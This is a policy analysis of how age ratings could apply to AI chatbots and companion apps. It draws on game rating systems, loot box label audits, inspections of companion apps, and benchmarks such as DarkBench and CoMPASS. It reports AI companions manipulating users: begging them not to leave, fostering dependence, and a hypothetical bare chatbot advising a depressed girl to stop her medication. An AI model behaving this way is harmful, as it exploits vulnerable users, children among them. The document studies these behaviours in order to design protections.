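Suppose the companion starts to flirt. PEGI has no feature minimum for romance, so the rater would have to use its content rules. Ask About Games' *PEGI RATINGS* puts sexual innuendo and implied sex at 12, sexual activity shown without genitals at 16, and strong depictions that show genitals at 18. A companion that only flirted would stay at 12. Those rules mostly concern what a game shows, so a rater would have to decide how to apply them to a companion that describes sex in words.

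Apple's rule for romantic companions would raise the rating from 4+ to 18+. In the points scheme, romance adds 3 points, which brings the companion's total to 13 and its rating to 18.

| Product | PEGI by analogy | Apple's default table | Points, memory = 2 | Points, memory = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | 3 | 4+ | 3 (0 points) | 3 (0 points) |
| Companion | 12 | 4+ | 16 (10 points) | 16 (11 points) |
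| Assistant | 3 | 16+ | 12 (8 points) | 16 (9 points) |
| Companion with romance | 12 | 18+ | 18 (13 points) | 18 (14 points) |

The schemes agree only on the tutor. One answer about flirting moves the companion from Apple's lowest age rating to its highest, even though it already remembered the user and pressed her to return. The same answer doesn't change its PEGI rating unless the flirting becomes more explicit.

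### Credit for protective settings

All these ages apply when the features are on. According to Bird & Bird, PEGI lowers the minimum age for time-limited offers from 12 to 7 if spending is off until a parent enables it.

Hardly anyone uses this credit. The USK can also give a lower age rating when spending is off by default, but it saw only one game do this in two years, according to the Better Internet for Kids notes of PEGI's June briefing. PEGI said at the briefing that the industry could earn lower ratings this way but wasn't doing so.

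The most likely reason is money. Many parents never change a default, so a publisher that turns spending off by default loses sales to existing players, while the lower rating only might attract younger ones. If the change halved the number of paying players, the lower rating would have to double the game's audience to make up the loss, assuming new players spent as much on average as existing players did after the change.

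The credit can also fail to change the rating. If the companion's developer turned spending off by default, the countdown offer's rating would drop from 12 to 7, but the falling friendship level would keep the product at 12. The developer would lose sales without getting a lower rating. The same presumably happens to many games whose violence already puts them at 12 or higher.

German publishers have easier ways to avoid a higher rating. Elisabeth Secker, the USK's managing director, said in an interview published by the trade association game – Verband der deutschen Games-Branche that some games had avoided one by limiting spending or playing time, or by letting parents switch off purchases. The association's *Stellungnahme zum Hearing 2* (2026), a submission to a German government commission, adds that publishing the odds for loot boxes also counts in a game's favour. A publisher that can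 get credit for letting parents switch off purchases has little reason to turn them off by default.

The difference between the two kinds of switch matters most in families where nobody opens the settings. In PEGI's survey, 6% of parents of children aged 6 to 12 and 25% of parents of teenagers said they did not regulate online interactions in games at all. PEGI's presentation lists moving from opt-out controls to features that are off by default as one of its next questions.

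Apple gives less credit for safeguards. It asks developers whether an app has parental controls or age checks, but neither lowers the age by itself. It gives explicit credit only for disabling social media for under-13s, and that credit doesn't change the ages for social media in Brazil, South Korea and Vietnam.

For chatbots, credits could suit memory and notifications better than purchases, because turning these features off doesn't directly stop anyone from paying. An illustrative scale for a child's account might look like this:

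| Setting | Memory points | Daily message points |
|---|---|---|
| On, with no limits | 2 | 2 |
| On, with limits | 1 | 1 |
| Off until a parent turns it on | 0 | 0 |

Limited memory might mean a short list of study preferences that the child can see and delete. Limited messages might mean no messages at night, though a board would have to define when night begins. European Commission guidelines already call for notification settings that respect children's "core sleep hours", and game – Verband der deutschen Games-Branche objects that the guidelines don't give suitable bedtimes for each age.

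If the developer turned both features off by default, the companion's total would fall from 10 points to 6 and its rating from 16 to 12. Limiting both features would lower the total only to 8, but that also gives a rating of 12, so most developers would choose the limits. A board that wanted the stronger protection could give credit only for turning features off by default, but developers might then ignore the credit, as they have with spending.

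A company might also ask for credit for something the law already requires, such as the defaults that Adam's Law sets in California. The USK's guiding criteria count a precaution whether or not the law requires it. This is sensible because the rating describes the risk to the child, which doesn't depend on why the company reduced it.

Defaults also leave parents with a choice. In PEGI's survey, 52% of parents preferred to decide for themselves, and another 23% would accept an outside decision if they could override it. A parent can turn on a tutor's memory in a minute, but if a store enforces a 16 rating, she may have no way to make an exception for a sensible 14-year-old.

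### One number for different risks

When memory counts for 3 points, the companion and the assistant both get an age rating of 16, so the rating doesn't show the difference between pressing a child to come back and spending money from a saved card.

Some of the risks don't follow age closely either. The USK told the European Commission that risks from behaviour and interaction depend more on social dynamics and design than on a user's biological age, and that knowing someone's age does not prevent excessive use. A lonely 17-year-old could find it harder to leave the companion than a 13-year-old who has football practice every evening.

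This is a good argument against printing only the number. The companion's rating could carry two of the USK's existing labels, "Pressure to play excessively" and "Increased incentives to buy", and the assistant could have a tool label.

Adding reasons to an age rating doesn't solve the problem completely, because shops and parental controls still act on the number. But without the number they would have nothing to act on, and many parents rely on it. A rating board can reduce the problem by reserving high ages for features that become clearly less risky as children grow up, and using labels for the rest.

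### Useful tools and harmful bots

Strict floors can also keep useful products from teenagers. Apple's table puts the assistant at 16+ because of its browser, so a 14-year-old whose phone blocks apps above her age would also lose its help with her science project. The USK argues that children have a right to take part in digital life and that age checks that keep all minors out are disproportionate. A high floor for a common feature could have nearly the same effect.

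Content rules can do this as well. *Apple's Problem with Bodies* describes Silk, an app that has no images, feed or external links and contains only what the user writes in it. Apple's questionnaire still gave it a 16+, the same rating as an unrestricted browser.

A fourth, hypothetical product is a bare chat window with no name, memory, notifications or shop. Its developer has removed most of the model's safeguards, and it will readily tell a depressed girl to stop taking her medication. Judged by its features alone, it would get the same ratings as the tutor: a 3 from PEGI, a 4+ from Apple and no points.

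The problem with the assistant is easier to fix. Apple's 16+ applies when users can open any page, so the developer could offer teenagers a browser limited to approved sites. Teenagers would lose some useful pages but keep the rest of the assistant. A board could also set floors only for features that are precisely defined and where there is good reason for a floor, and exempt safer versions of those features.

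No adjustment to the feature rules would catch the bare chat window. Rating every chatbot 18 in case its replies were harmful would catch it, but would also bar children from using the tutor. Someone has to read the two products' replies to tell them apart.

### Letting output tests raise the age

A combined rating would use both kinds of evidence:

Age = the higher of the feature floor and the age from output tests

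The tests could raise the age rating but never lower it. If the tutor passed, it would keep its rating of 3. The bare chat window would go from 3 to 18. The companion would keep its 12 under PEGI's rules however polite its replies were, because its friendship level would still fall when a child went on holiday.

Test results should raise the age rating but never lower it, because a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. One harmful reply proves that the product can produce it, while a product that gives harmful replies can still pass by chance. A chatbot that gives a harmful reply at random three times in every thousand would get through a test of 1,000 replies without a failure about one time in twenty.

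Chance also affects how many failures a test finds. If a board allowed five harmful replies in a test of 1,000, a chatbot with a true rate of five in 1,000 would exceed the limit in nearly four tests out of ten, so two identical products could get different age ratings. The board could retest close cases with a larger sample, and it would need to use the same scripts for every product. For the most dangerous replies, such as those encouraging suicide, a single confirmed case should be enough to raise the age.

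Germany's committees already combine content and features, but they start with the content. When the final rating is always the higher of the two ages, the order doesn't change the result, only how much work is left for the second stage.

Features are a better starting point than output tests for rating chatbots. A developer can declare them before release, and they give the product an age straight away, while output tests take longer and go out of date as the model changes. The board could then spend most of its testing time on products with low floors, such as the tutor, whose ratings could rise the most. A product with a floor of 18 would need no output test to set its age, though adults might still want to know the results.

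Apple's questionnaire already covers both features and output to some extent. 9to5Mac reports that Apple told developers to take account of AI assistants and chatbots when they estimate how often an app shows sensitive content. The companion's developer would therefore have to consider its replies as well as its features. But the answers are estimates rather than test results, so two developers using the same model could easily give different ones.

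The label should also show which half of the formula set the age. If the companion is rated 12 because of its friendship level, its developer can remove the level and ask for a lower rating. If the bare chat window is rated 18 because of its replies, a parent needs to know that no setting in the app will make it safe.

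## Checking what developers declare, and rating again after updates

If a companion app has a countdown offer but its developer answers "no" when a rating form asks about them, any formula will give the wrong age rating. For most apps, nobody checks the answer before release, so a rating board needs to know how often developers get such answers wrong.

The best evidence comes from video games, where researchers have repeatedly checked loot box labels since the ESRB and PEGI announced their notice about random items in April 2020.

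### Two audits of loot box labels

Xiao (2023) carried out two audits in *Beneath the label*. For the first, he listed the games that either board had labelled for random items and looked each one up in the other board's database. Both boards had rated 66 of the games, and they disagreed about 40 (60.6%).

Most of the disagreements had an innocent explanation. PEGI invited publishers twice a year to add the label to older games, while the ESRB labelled only new submissions. As a result, FIFA 15 carried the label in Europe, but the first FIFA game to carry it in North America was FIFA 21. Xiao set aside 30 games that the boards had rated before the label existed and five with other explanations, such as a game whose publisher had blocked its loot boxes in Europe. That left 31 games, and one board or the other had wrongly failed to label five of them (16.1%).

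The lower figure is a fairer measure of how well the boards handle new submissions, while the higher one is closer to what a parent would have found when looking up a game already on sale. Neither figure includes games that both boards missed.

The ESRB made four of the five mistakes. In one case, Genshin Impact, a very popular game whose players pay for random draws of characters, went without the label for more than two years. The ESRB told Xiao that it had tested the game after release, but that these tests focused largely on content that might affect the age rating or content descriptors. In the other three cases, publishers submitted new editions of older games and the ESRB reused the old rating. PEGI made the fifth mistake, which also involved a resubmitted game.

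PEGI's raters play the games themselves, but the version they receive before release may not be connected to the publisher's servers, so the shop they see may have no loot boxes in it. PEGI therefore has to rely heavily on the publisher's answers about loot boxes.

The second audit covered Google Play, where the IARC questionnaire is the only step before release. Xiao randomly selected 100 games from 173 that earlier studies had found to sell loot boxes. Only 29 had the label. He played each of the other 71 for up to an hour and found loot boxes in all of them.

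IARC replied that the label had reached Google Play only in February 2022, and that games rated before then did not need it. Xiao was unconvinced because all 29 labelled games also dated from before then. Every unlabelled game had received a software update since February 2022, and IARC could have used any of those updates to require a new questionnaire.

Xiao then sent IARC a list of 84 unlabelled games. IARC agreed to label 79 and decided that the other five did not qualify, although he had screenshots of loot boxes in at least three of them. The strategy game Castle Clash had 15 separate listings on Google Play, and several days later only the English one, which Xiao had reported, carried the label. IARC refused to label Roblox or Minecraft, where users can sell random items in the things they make.

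### Other stores and later checks

The boards had suggested that stores with fewer products would label games more reliably than Google Play. In *Shopping around for loot box presence warning labels* (2023), Xiao found that this was true of three console and PC stores. Microsoft's store had the label on 89.1% of the games that needed it, Sony's on 70.3% and Nintendo's on 54.2%. But the Epic Games Store had it on only 7.1%, well below Google Play, so the number of products can't fully explain the differences. Some of the companies made corrections after the study.

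Later audits show little improvement. *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Lund, 2025) examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain before and after the industry's own rules took effect in July 2024. Only 23.5% of the games with loot boxes disclosed them. The researchers had sent their first results to Apple and to Ukie, the trade association that published the rules, but every game that broke the rules in the first round was still breaking them months later. Ukie told mobilegamer.biz that it was "not a regulator".

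Making the rating compulsory did not solve the problem in Australia. The University of Sydney's *Kids exposed* (2025) reports that a year after the new minimum ages took effect, 20% of the top 100 games in Apple's store and 48% of those on Google Play had too low a rating. These figures may be slightly too high. The rules cover older games only if an update adds or alters loot boxes, according to the researchers' article in Pearls and Irritations, *Loot boxes are still rife in kids' mobile games*. The team counted games that had loot boxes and had been updated, which might include some whose loot boxes had not changed.

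The researchers also found that 30 of the 31 games they examined more closely displayed conflicting ages. The puzzle game Gardenscapes was rated G on Google Play and 4+ in Apple's store, but its privacy policy gave an age of 16.

Britain's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), has since tried a different approach. Its *Enforcement Notice Disclosure of loot boxes in app stores* treats a store listing as an advertisement. The ASA says publishers should mention loot boxes where customers will see the information before downloading, and should not rely on them opening extra sections to find it. MLex's *Disclose 'loot box' clearly on Apple, Google app stores* (2026) dates the notice to February, and the ASA planned to begin monitoring on 26 May 2026.

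Few of these failures prove that a developer lied. Some developers had answered an old form that didn't ask about loot boxes, and others may have answered correctly and added loot boxes later. A penalty for false declarations would not apply to either group, but a rule requiring developers to answer again would cover both.

An inspection can also miss features that appear late. Xiao and Lund estimate that an hour of play reveals the loot boxes in at least 80% of the games that have them, but some games start selling them only after many hours. Chatbots could pose the same problem if, for example, a companion waits until the second week to ask the user to subscribe.

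### Inspecting five companion apps

*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) shows what a full inspection of a chatbot's features involves. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues listed more than 130 companion apps and chose five of the most widely used: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script on a factory-reset Android phone and recorded the screen.

The inspection had three rounds. In the first, the researcher opened an account and created a character. In the second, the researcher went through every menu, sent a few messages and tried features such as memory, voice and image generation. In the third, the researcher bought some in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and then cancelled. The team also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours, recorded any notifications, and then reopened the app and sent a message.

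The annotators worked from a template of questions about misleading or missing information, choices presented unfairly, human-like design, stereotypes and erotic material, and technical faults. The whole team annotated the first round together, then dropped questions that had produced few answers and reworded unclear ones. In later rounds, two people annotated each app independently, then met to compare notes.

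They recorded 575 observations across the five apps. The table combines the two main kinds of dark pattern and adds each character's reply when the researcher said they would unsubscribe and delete the app.

| App | Misleading information or unfair choices | Human-like design | Reply to the user leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 50 | 51 | Asked what was making the user want to cancel |
| Nomi | 37 | 25 | Begged the user not to go |
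| HiWaifu | 35 | 19 | Sounded slightly hurt, then walked away |
| Linky | 34 | 18 | Asked why the user would do that |
| Paradot | 31 | 58 | Sent a picture of the character with a blank expression |

These totals are unsuitable as scores. An app with more screens has more places to find a problem, and a tiny "X" beside a large "subscribe" button counts as much as a false claim about memory. Each reply in the last column also comes from a single attempt, and another attempt might have produced a different reply.

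The specific features the team found are more useful to a rater, who could establish them without deciding whether the characters were manipulative. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day, and all three had levels for the relationship with a character. Linky had a game in which users spent in-app currency on randomly drawn cards. It also sent dozens of notifications a day, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. Under PEGI's rules for games, the daily rewards would set a minimum age of 7, and the cards would probably raise it to 16.

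After each pair of annotators had talked, they still disagreed about roughly 6% of the dark patterns on average. They disagreed on 12% for an open-ended question about patterns that the template didn't list, for example over when an ordinary advertisement becomes manipulative. For human-like design, they disagreed about only five of 171 observations. Because the pairs had already talked, these figures don't show how often two people working alone would have noticed the same things. A board that planned to send one inspector per app would need to measure that first.

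Rauh and colleagues describe the apps as a new user would have found them in November 2025. They did not use the apps long enough to unlock the higher levels or see how memory developed. They also registered as a man who wanted to chat with women, which may have affected how much erotic material appeared. An inspector rating an app for children would need to repeat the test with a child's account.

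### Testing conversational habits automatically

An inspector can count notifications but can't have hundreds of conversations with every chatbot. Researchers have automated these conversations by using one program to send messages and another to judge the replies.

The simplest tests send the chatbot a single message. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 messages covering six dark patterns, some written by hand and the rest by language models in the same style. One describes a terrible day and asks the chatbot to be a friend. Three language models then judged whether each reply contained the pattern being tested.

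Across 14 models, an average of 77% of the replies to such messages showed what the researchers call "user retention". Rates ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B, though all of these models are now old. The name is slightly misleading, because the judges looked for attempts to create a sense of friendship, and a chatbot can be friendly without trying to stop anyone from leaving. The messages ask for a friend, so the test measures what a chatbot does on request rather than by default.

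Kran and colleagues also had people annotate 1,680 of the exchanges. They compared these annotations with the three AI judges' ratings using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was fairly good for user retention, at 0.62 to 0.72. For flattery it ranged from 0.27 to 0.73, so a chatbot's result could depend heavily on which judge a board chose.

INTIMA, a benchmark for companion-like behaviour, also uses single messages. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) reports that INTIMA has 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours, and that its judges classify each reply as encouraging companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. Replies that encouraged companionship were the most common across the five models tested.

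Tests that use single messages miss habits that develop during a conversation. AnthroBench tested for 14 human-like behaviours over five exchanges. For nine of them, at least half of the cases appeared only after the first exchange. Newer tests therefore use a second model to play the user, as *CompanionSafe* did. *CogManip* (2026) gives its simulated user a profile and a situation, then scores the chatbot from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies.

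Singh and colleagues made the simulated user grow steadily more attached over up to 12 exchanges. One of their four characters, Ray, is a widowed retiree who starts with small talk. In some conversations he then treats the chatbot as a person, expresses affection for it or relies on it in place of other people. In others he does all three, and in ordinary conversations, included for comparison, he does none. The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models that were free to use in April 2026. Judges scored each reply from 0, for maintaining a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment. A Grok model scored 3 for telling a user to "come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7".

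The average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older Grok model. Models from the same company tended to behave alike, whatever their size. This suggests that companies can influence these habits through training, and could therefore respond to a rating that penalised them.

The judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, are the weak point. Each scored every reply, and they ranked the eight models in almost exactly the same order, but Claude gave a 0 to 52% of the replies and GPT to only 9%. In the ordinary conversations, Claude's scores averaged 0.29 and GPT's averaged 1.21. If a board raised the age rating of any chatbot that averaged more than 1, the typical model would keep its rating under Claude's scores and get a higher one under GPT's, even before the user had shown any attachment.

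Such tests are therefore safer for comparing chatbots than for applying a fixed limit. If a board needs a limit, it should name the judge and the exact version, and check the scores against human ratings whenever it changes either.

Two other gaps matter for age ratings. Singh and colleagues left out child characters because judges might have scored replies to a child differently. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their products. A rater should run the tests on the finished app, using a child's account, even though this is slower than testing the model directly.

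### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a chatbot resists in 5% of the conversations in which a user says goodbye. The chance that a rater doesn't see this in one test is 0.95, and the chance of not seeing it in *n* tests is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. The rater wants that chance to be no more than 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The rater therefore needs 59 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Rarer behaviour requires many more:

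| How often the chatbot does it | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Seeing the behaviour once doesn't establish how common it is. To estimate a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, the rater would need around 456 conversations.

The judge's mistakes also add up. If an AI judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless goodbyes, a chatbot whose goodbyes are all harmless has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm in 59 conversations. Someone should read every flagged reply before it affects a rating, which is manageable because there would usually be only one or two false alarms.

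The calculation also assumes that every conversation has the same 5% chance of including a plea. If the chatbot pleads only with people who have used it for a month, no number of conversations on new accounts will reveal it. The rater would have to keep some accounts active for weeks, or ask the developer whether the chatbot's instructions change as the relationship progresses.

### How a product changes after its rating

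A chatbot app can change without the user installing anything. Many apps load their settings from the company's server each time they open, so the company can turn on daily messages for every user within hours. An app store that reviews only new versions would miss this change. To check for such changes, a rater could ask the developer for a list of the settings it controls remotely and their current values for children's accounts.

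Companies also try features on some users before releasing them to everyone. If a streak is active on 10% of accounts, a rater with one account will probably never see it, however many conversations they have. By the same arithmetic as before, they would need 29 accounts for a 95% chance of finding it. Requiring developers to declare every version that a child might receive, and giving the product the strictest rating that any version warrants, would take much less work.

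Replacing a product's model doesn't change its settings but can change all its conversational habits at once, so a rater would need to repeat the conversation tests but not the questionnaire.

On platforms where users make the characters, the product changes even when the company does nothing. Roblox has the same problem with user-made games, and according to notes from Better Internet for Kids, it will soon adopt the IARC system so that individual games get their own PEGI ratings. Character creators may not label their characters honestly, so a rater could test the most popular characters every month instead of relying on those labels. This would cover most conversations but not the newest or strangest characters.

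### PEGI's return to existing games

PEGI told the June 2026 meeting that from 1 October it would review existing games and reclassify some of them. It saw little point in rating FIFA 23 again when FIFA 27 was about to come out, because a game sold on disc has a natural lifespan. It gave higher priority to online games that keep changing. By this reasoning, nearly every chatbot would also be a higher priority.

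PEGI can deal with loot boxes fairly easily because it already has much clearer information about which games contain them. It said these games would move to 16, whether they were new or old. But its records don't cover pressure to play, so it can't search them for games that punish players for staying away. Someone would have to ask the publishers or play the games again.

A chatbot board can avoid this by asking about more features than it currently uses. Even if memory doesn't affect the age rating today, the form could record whether it is on by default and who can change it. If research later justified a minimum age, the board could apply it to every existing product immediately. Each extra question takes developers time, but far less than a second questionnaire for every app in the store.

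### What should trigger a new rating

Xiao proposed that publishers complete the questionnaire again every year, or at least after a major update, and that boards review the highest-grossing games every three months. Chatbot ratings need more specific triggers for renewal, because a "major update" could mean a new colour scheme or a new model.

| Trigger | What the board requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
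| A listed feature is added, removed or switched on by default | New answers before the change reaches children | A possible delay to the launch |
| A new model or rewritten persona instructions | The same scripted conversations as before | Computing, and staff to read flagged replies |
| A trial on some children's accounts | A declaration of every version in the trial | Less freedom for the company to experiment |
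| A year since the last declaration | The whole questionnaire again | Paperwork for developers who have changed nothing |
| A change in the rating rules | A new calculation from stored answers | Almost nothing, unless the form never asked about the feature |
| A credible complaint or failed spot check | An inspection by a person | Several days of skilled work |

The second trigger would occur most often, but it needn't be expensive. Testing ten habits with 59 conversations each would take 590 conversations. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, staff would have to read about a dozen false alarms. A full walk-through like the one by Rauh and colleagues costs far more, so a board should save it for new products, major changes to features and serious complaints.

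Small changes to a model are harder to deal with because a company may adjust the model's instructions several times a week. Testing every adjustment would be excessive, but if all of them were exempt, a company could make large changes in small steps. Running the same scripts on the live product every month would catch most lasting changes, however the company classified them.

Rating a product again after an update should also be able to lower its age rating. The game Brawl Stars still had its loot box label in January 2023, although its developer had removed the loot boxes. If the developer of an AI companion removes a streak and the age rating stays the same for a year, the developer has less reason to remove another such feature. But a rating that moved between 12 and 16 every few weeks would confuse parents, so a ratings board might raise a product's age rating immediately and lower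 it only after the product had passed two or three monthly tests.

Some developers won't reply. Xiao suggested attaching a notice to their games saying that nobody could confirm whether they contained loot boxes. PEGI objected that many harmless games would then carry the notice and parents would stop paying attention to it. For chatbots, a board could treat an unanswered question as a "yes" when calculating the age rating. Some harmless, abandoned apps would then get too high an age rating, but developers who still maintained their apps could correct the rating in a few minutes.

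A rating board can't rely on complaints to prompt its checks, even though they require the least work from it. The ESRB told Xiao that it had never received a complaint about an inaccurate label, even though millions of people could see that Genshin Impact sold random characters.

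## Who issues the rating, and what makes it bind

A rating board that finds an undeclared feature can correct the label only if it has some power over the company. An industry board, an app store or a government could rate chatbots, and each would get its power from a different source.

| Issuer | Source of power | Conflict of interest | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry board | Console makers refuse unrated games | The companies it rates pay for it and can sell elsewhere | Stores that don't require its ratings |
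| App store | Control over which apps people can install | A share of the sales that a high rating might reduce | Websites, toys and other devices |
| State authority | Fines, bans and lawsuits | Pressure to act against unpopular companies | Few staff, national borders and free speech law |

### An industry board and its gatekeepers

PEGI gets its power from the console makers. A publisher can't release a game across the range of consoles without a PEGI rating, according to Better Internet for Kids' notes on PEGI's June 2026 briefing. Staff at the Dutch institute NICAM and Britain's Games Rating Authority play the games and decide the ratings, which limits publishers' influence over the result.

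Two large stores are outside this system. Apple has its own ratings, and Steam, the main store for PC games, shows a PEGI rating only if the publisher wants one. One complaint was that Steam was attracting developers because it had fewer rules. Because the rating is optional on Steam, PEGI is limited in how strict it can be. A publisher that dislikes a 16 rating for its loot boxes can put more effort into selling on Steam.

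PEGI also told the meeting that self-regulation needs some government pressure and industry adoption to prevent regulation that would be worse for the platforms. An industry board therefore has a reason to be strict enough to satisfy governments, but that may be less strict than the evidence justifies.

The law firm Osborne Clarke describes PEGI's system as compulsory and legally enforced in the UK and much of the EU. PEGI itself sounds less certain. Its presentation lists "Legal grounding for PEGI?" as a next step and puts sanctions "at the very end" of its enforcement process. The difference may come from how people buy games. A British shop can break the law by selling a disc to a child below its age rating, while enforcement of a download's rating depends mostly on the store's own rules.

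Downloads now make up most of the market. PEGI used to issue about 1,500 licences a year and now issues that many in a day. According to its presentation, console stores have tens of thousands of games, and platforms where users make the games have several million. PEGI hopes that the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, or the planned Digital Fairness Act will help it get its ratings onto Steam.

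### App stores and governments

An app store can remove an app whose developer gave false answers, and the phone's parental controls can enforce the age rating automatically. But Apple and Google take a commission on many in-app purchases, so if a companion app sells outfits for its character, a high age rating could cost the store money as well as the developer. This doesn't prove that stores rate leniently, and Apple was stricter than it needed to be with BlueMail. Still, a parent who thinks a store's rating is too low has no outside body like PEGI's complaints board to appeal to.

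Some governments have given app stores more rules to enforce. Texas requires the stores to block minors from downloading apps without a parent's consent, and in July 2026 the US Supreme Court let the state enforce this law, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand*. Parents who must approve each download have a good reason to check the rating first.

A state authority can fine a company whether or not it sells through a store. Irvin and colleagues explain that Connecticut's attorney general can treat violations of the state's new companion law as unfair or deceptive trade practices, but individuals can't sue under it. An attorney general can also demand internal records, which no rating board can do.

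An attorney general usually acts after something has gone wrong and can pursue only a few cases. Most American attorneys general are elected, so they may pursue a famous company before an obscure app with worse features. A ministry that sets minimum ages in advance is biased toward strict ratings, because newspapers will blame it if a companion chatbot harms a child, but few people will notice if an excessive rating keeps thousands of children from using a good tutor.

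Germany reduces these problems by combining an industry-owned board with a state representative who issues the rating. The board provides people who know the products, and the state makes the rating binding. The arrangement still depends on companies submitting their products.

### When there is no console

A teenager can open a companion chatbot in a web browser without going through a console maker or an app store. For a rating to bind there, someone else would have to refuse unrated products.

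The company that supplies the underlying model could enforce the rating for many small products. OpenAI suspended the toymaker FoloToy after testers published their findings, and a supplier could also require a rating before selling its model for children's products. But suppliers earn money from every customer, and a developer can avoid them by downloading an open model. Payment companies could refuse to process subscriptions for unrated companions, but this would not affect free ones. Toyshops and schools could also require a rating for the conversational AI products they buy.

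Chatbots inside games are easier to rate because the game already needs a rating. Irvin and colleagues describe inZOI, a life simulation whose characters can have persistent memory and unscripted dialogue, and an Ubisoft experiment with AI squadmates who respond to the player's voice. PEGI could ask about those characters on the form it uses for the rest of the game. Fortnite's Darth Vader used Google's Gemini and voice software from ElevenLabs, so the game's publisher would also have to report when either supplier changed its model.

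A game's rating wouldn't cover the same character outside the game. The lawyers advise publishers not to offer game characters through separate apps or messaging services, because doing so makes the characters look more like companions under the law.

Connecticut is trying an incentive that doesn't depend on any store. Its consumer protection department will run a pilot programme for outside organisations that check AI models against good practice. A company sued over an injury or damaged property can then show the court that an approved organisation had verified its model.

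The benefit is limited. The company can't use the verification against the attorney general, and it loses the benefit altogether if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make required corrections. Still, companies can be sued over a website as easily as over an app, so they might seek verification even if no app store required it. This incentive would be weaker for a company that has run out of money, because it has much less to lose in a lawsuit.

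None of these substitutes can enforce a rating as strongly as a console maker, which controls both the device and its shop. A rating would probably bind websites only if it were backed by a legal duty.

### Whether ratings change behaviour

In PEGI's survey of parents, half of those who knew the age icons said they always followed them. A quarter used them without always following them, and 17% never used them when buying. If these figures are right, about 40% of all parents surveyed always follow the ratings.

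PEGI supplied the figures itself, and they are slightly inconsistent. In one chart, 79% of parents were aware of the icons, but the next chart is based on 4,348 parents who knew them, which is 85% of the 5,114 surveyed. The discrepancy makes little difference to the result. A bigger problem is that parents may not want to admit to an interviewer that they ignore advice about their children.

Shops provide better evidence because the US Federal Trade Commission has tested them. It sent teenagers aged 13 to 16 into shops, without an adult, to try to buy games rated Mature 17+. In 2000, 85% succeeded. By 2013, only 13% did, although no national law required shops to refuse. An industry rating can evidently change what shops do, but the test couldn't show whether teenagers got the games another way.

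A high age rating may also attract children. In *Age and Violent-Content Labels Make Video Games Forbidden Fruits for Youth* (2009), Nije Bijvank and colleagues asked 310 young people aged 7 to 17 how much they wanted to play invented games with different PEGI labels. Higher age ratings and warnings about violence made the games more attractive. The participants never had to find or buy a game, so the study doesn't show that the labels made them play more. But an 18+ label on an AI girlfriend could well attract a 15-year-old boy, while a label that describes a feature, such as "Remembers past conversations", seems less likely to.

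Feature labels have a different problem, which is that people don't understand them. Garrett, Drummond and colleagues tested the loot box notices in *Current loot box warnings are ineffective for informing consumers* (2023). The privacy labels in Apple's app store have a similar problem. In *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022), Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users and found that unfamiliar terms and a confusing layout led to misunderstandings.

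Both studies suggest that a board should show its labels to parents before adopting them, though neither study tested chatbots. "Persistent memory: on" may mean little to someone who has never used a chatbot. "Remembers what your child tells it" would probably be clearer, and a board could find out in a week by asking parents what each version meant.

### What a rating offers adults

An age rating of 18 doesn't help a 45-year-old choose between two AI companions. He might want to know whether either will message him every day, prolong the chat when he says goodbye or keep his conversations for years. Most experiments on companion features had adult participants, so labels for adults would have at least as much evidence to support them as labels for children.

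The labels would be most useful to users before they became attached to a companion. If they had already spent two years with the same character, reading that it discourages people from leaving might confirm what they had noticed without making it easier to leave. A setting that switched the behaviour off would help them more by then.

A label can also bind a company that had no obligation to publish one. If the company states that its companion never sends the first message, and the companion then sends one every morning, a consumer regulator can treat the statement as deceptive. The Federal Trade Commission has long brought cases of this kind over broken privacy promises. A precise feature label makes such a case fairly easy to prove because the regulator only has to check the messages on a phone, while a claim like "safe for teenagers" would be much harder to disprove.

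### Content and design in American law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts governments but not private companies, so the ESRB and Apple can give a game any age rating they choose. A state that sets or enforces a rating may have to defend it in court.

Rules about content are the hardest to defend. If a rule depends on what someone says, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must prove a compelling need and choose the least restrictive way to meet it. If a rule restricts speech regardless of its message, the state needs an important purpose and must not burden much more speech than necessary. Rules about conduct that isn't speech face an even easier test.

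California's law banning the sale of violent games to anyone under 18 failed the strict test when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* in 2011. The state argued that games were a special case because the player takes part in the violence, but the majority saw nothing new in this, since readers had for decades been choosing how stories unfold. The majority also found that the research on violent games showed correlation at best, and that the ESRB's voluntary system already did much of what the state wanted.

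Much of the research on companion chatbots and children is also correlational, so a state that banned these chatbots because of what they say might lose for the same reason. But the Court was considering interactive violence, which is a kind of content, and did not have to decide whether a state could restrict randomized purchases or midnight notifications.

Recent social media cases offer a closer comparison. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards, but did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to what users do. California bars companies from showing children algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge again refused to block that law,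 telling Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms that predict what will interest users aren't protected speech.

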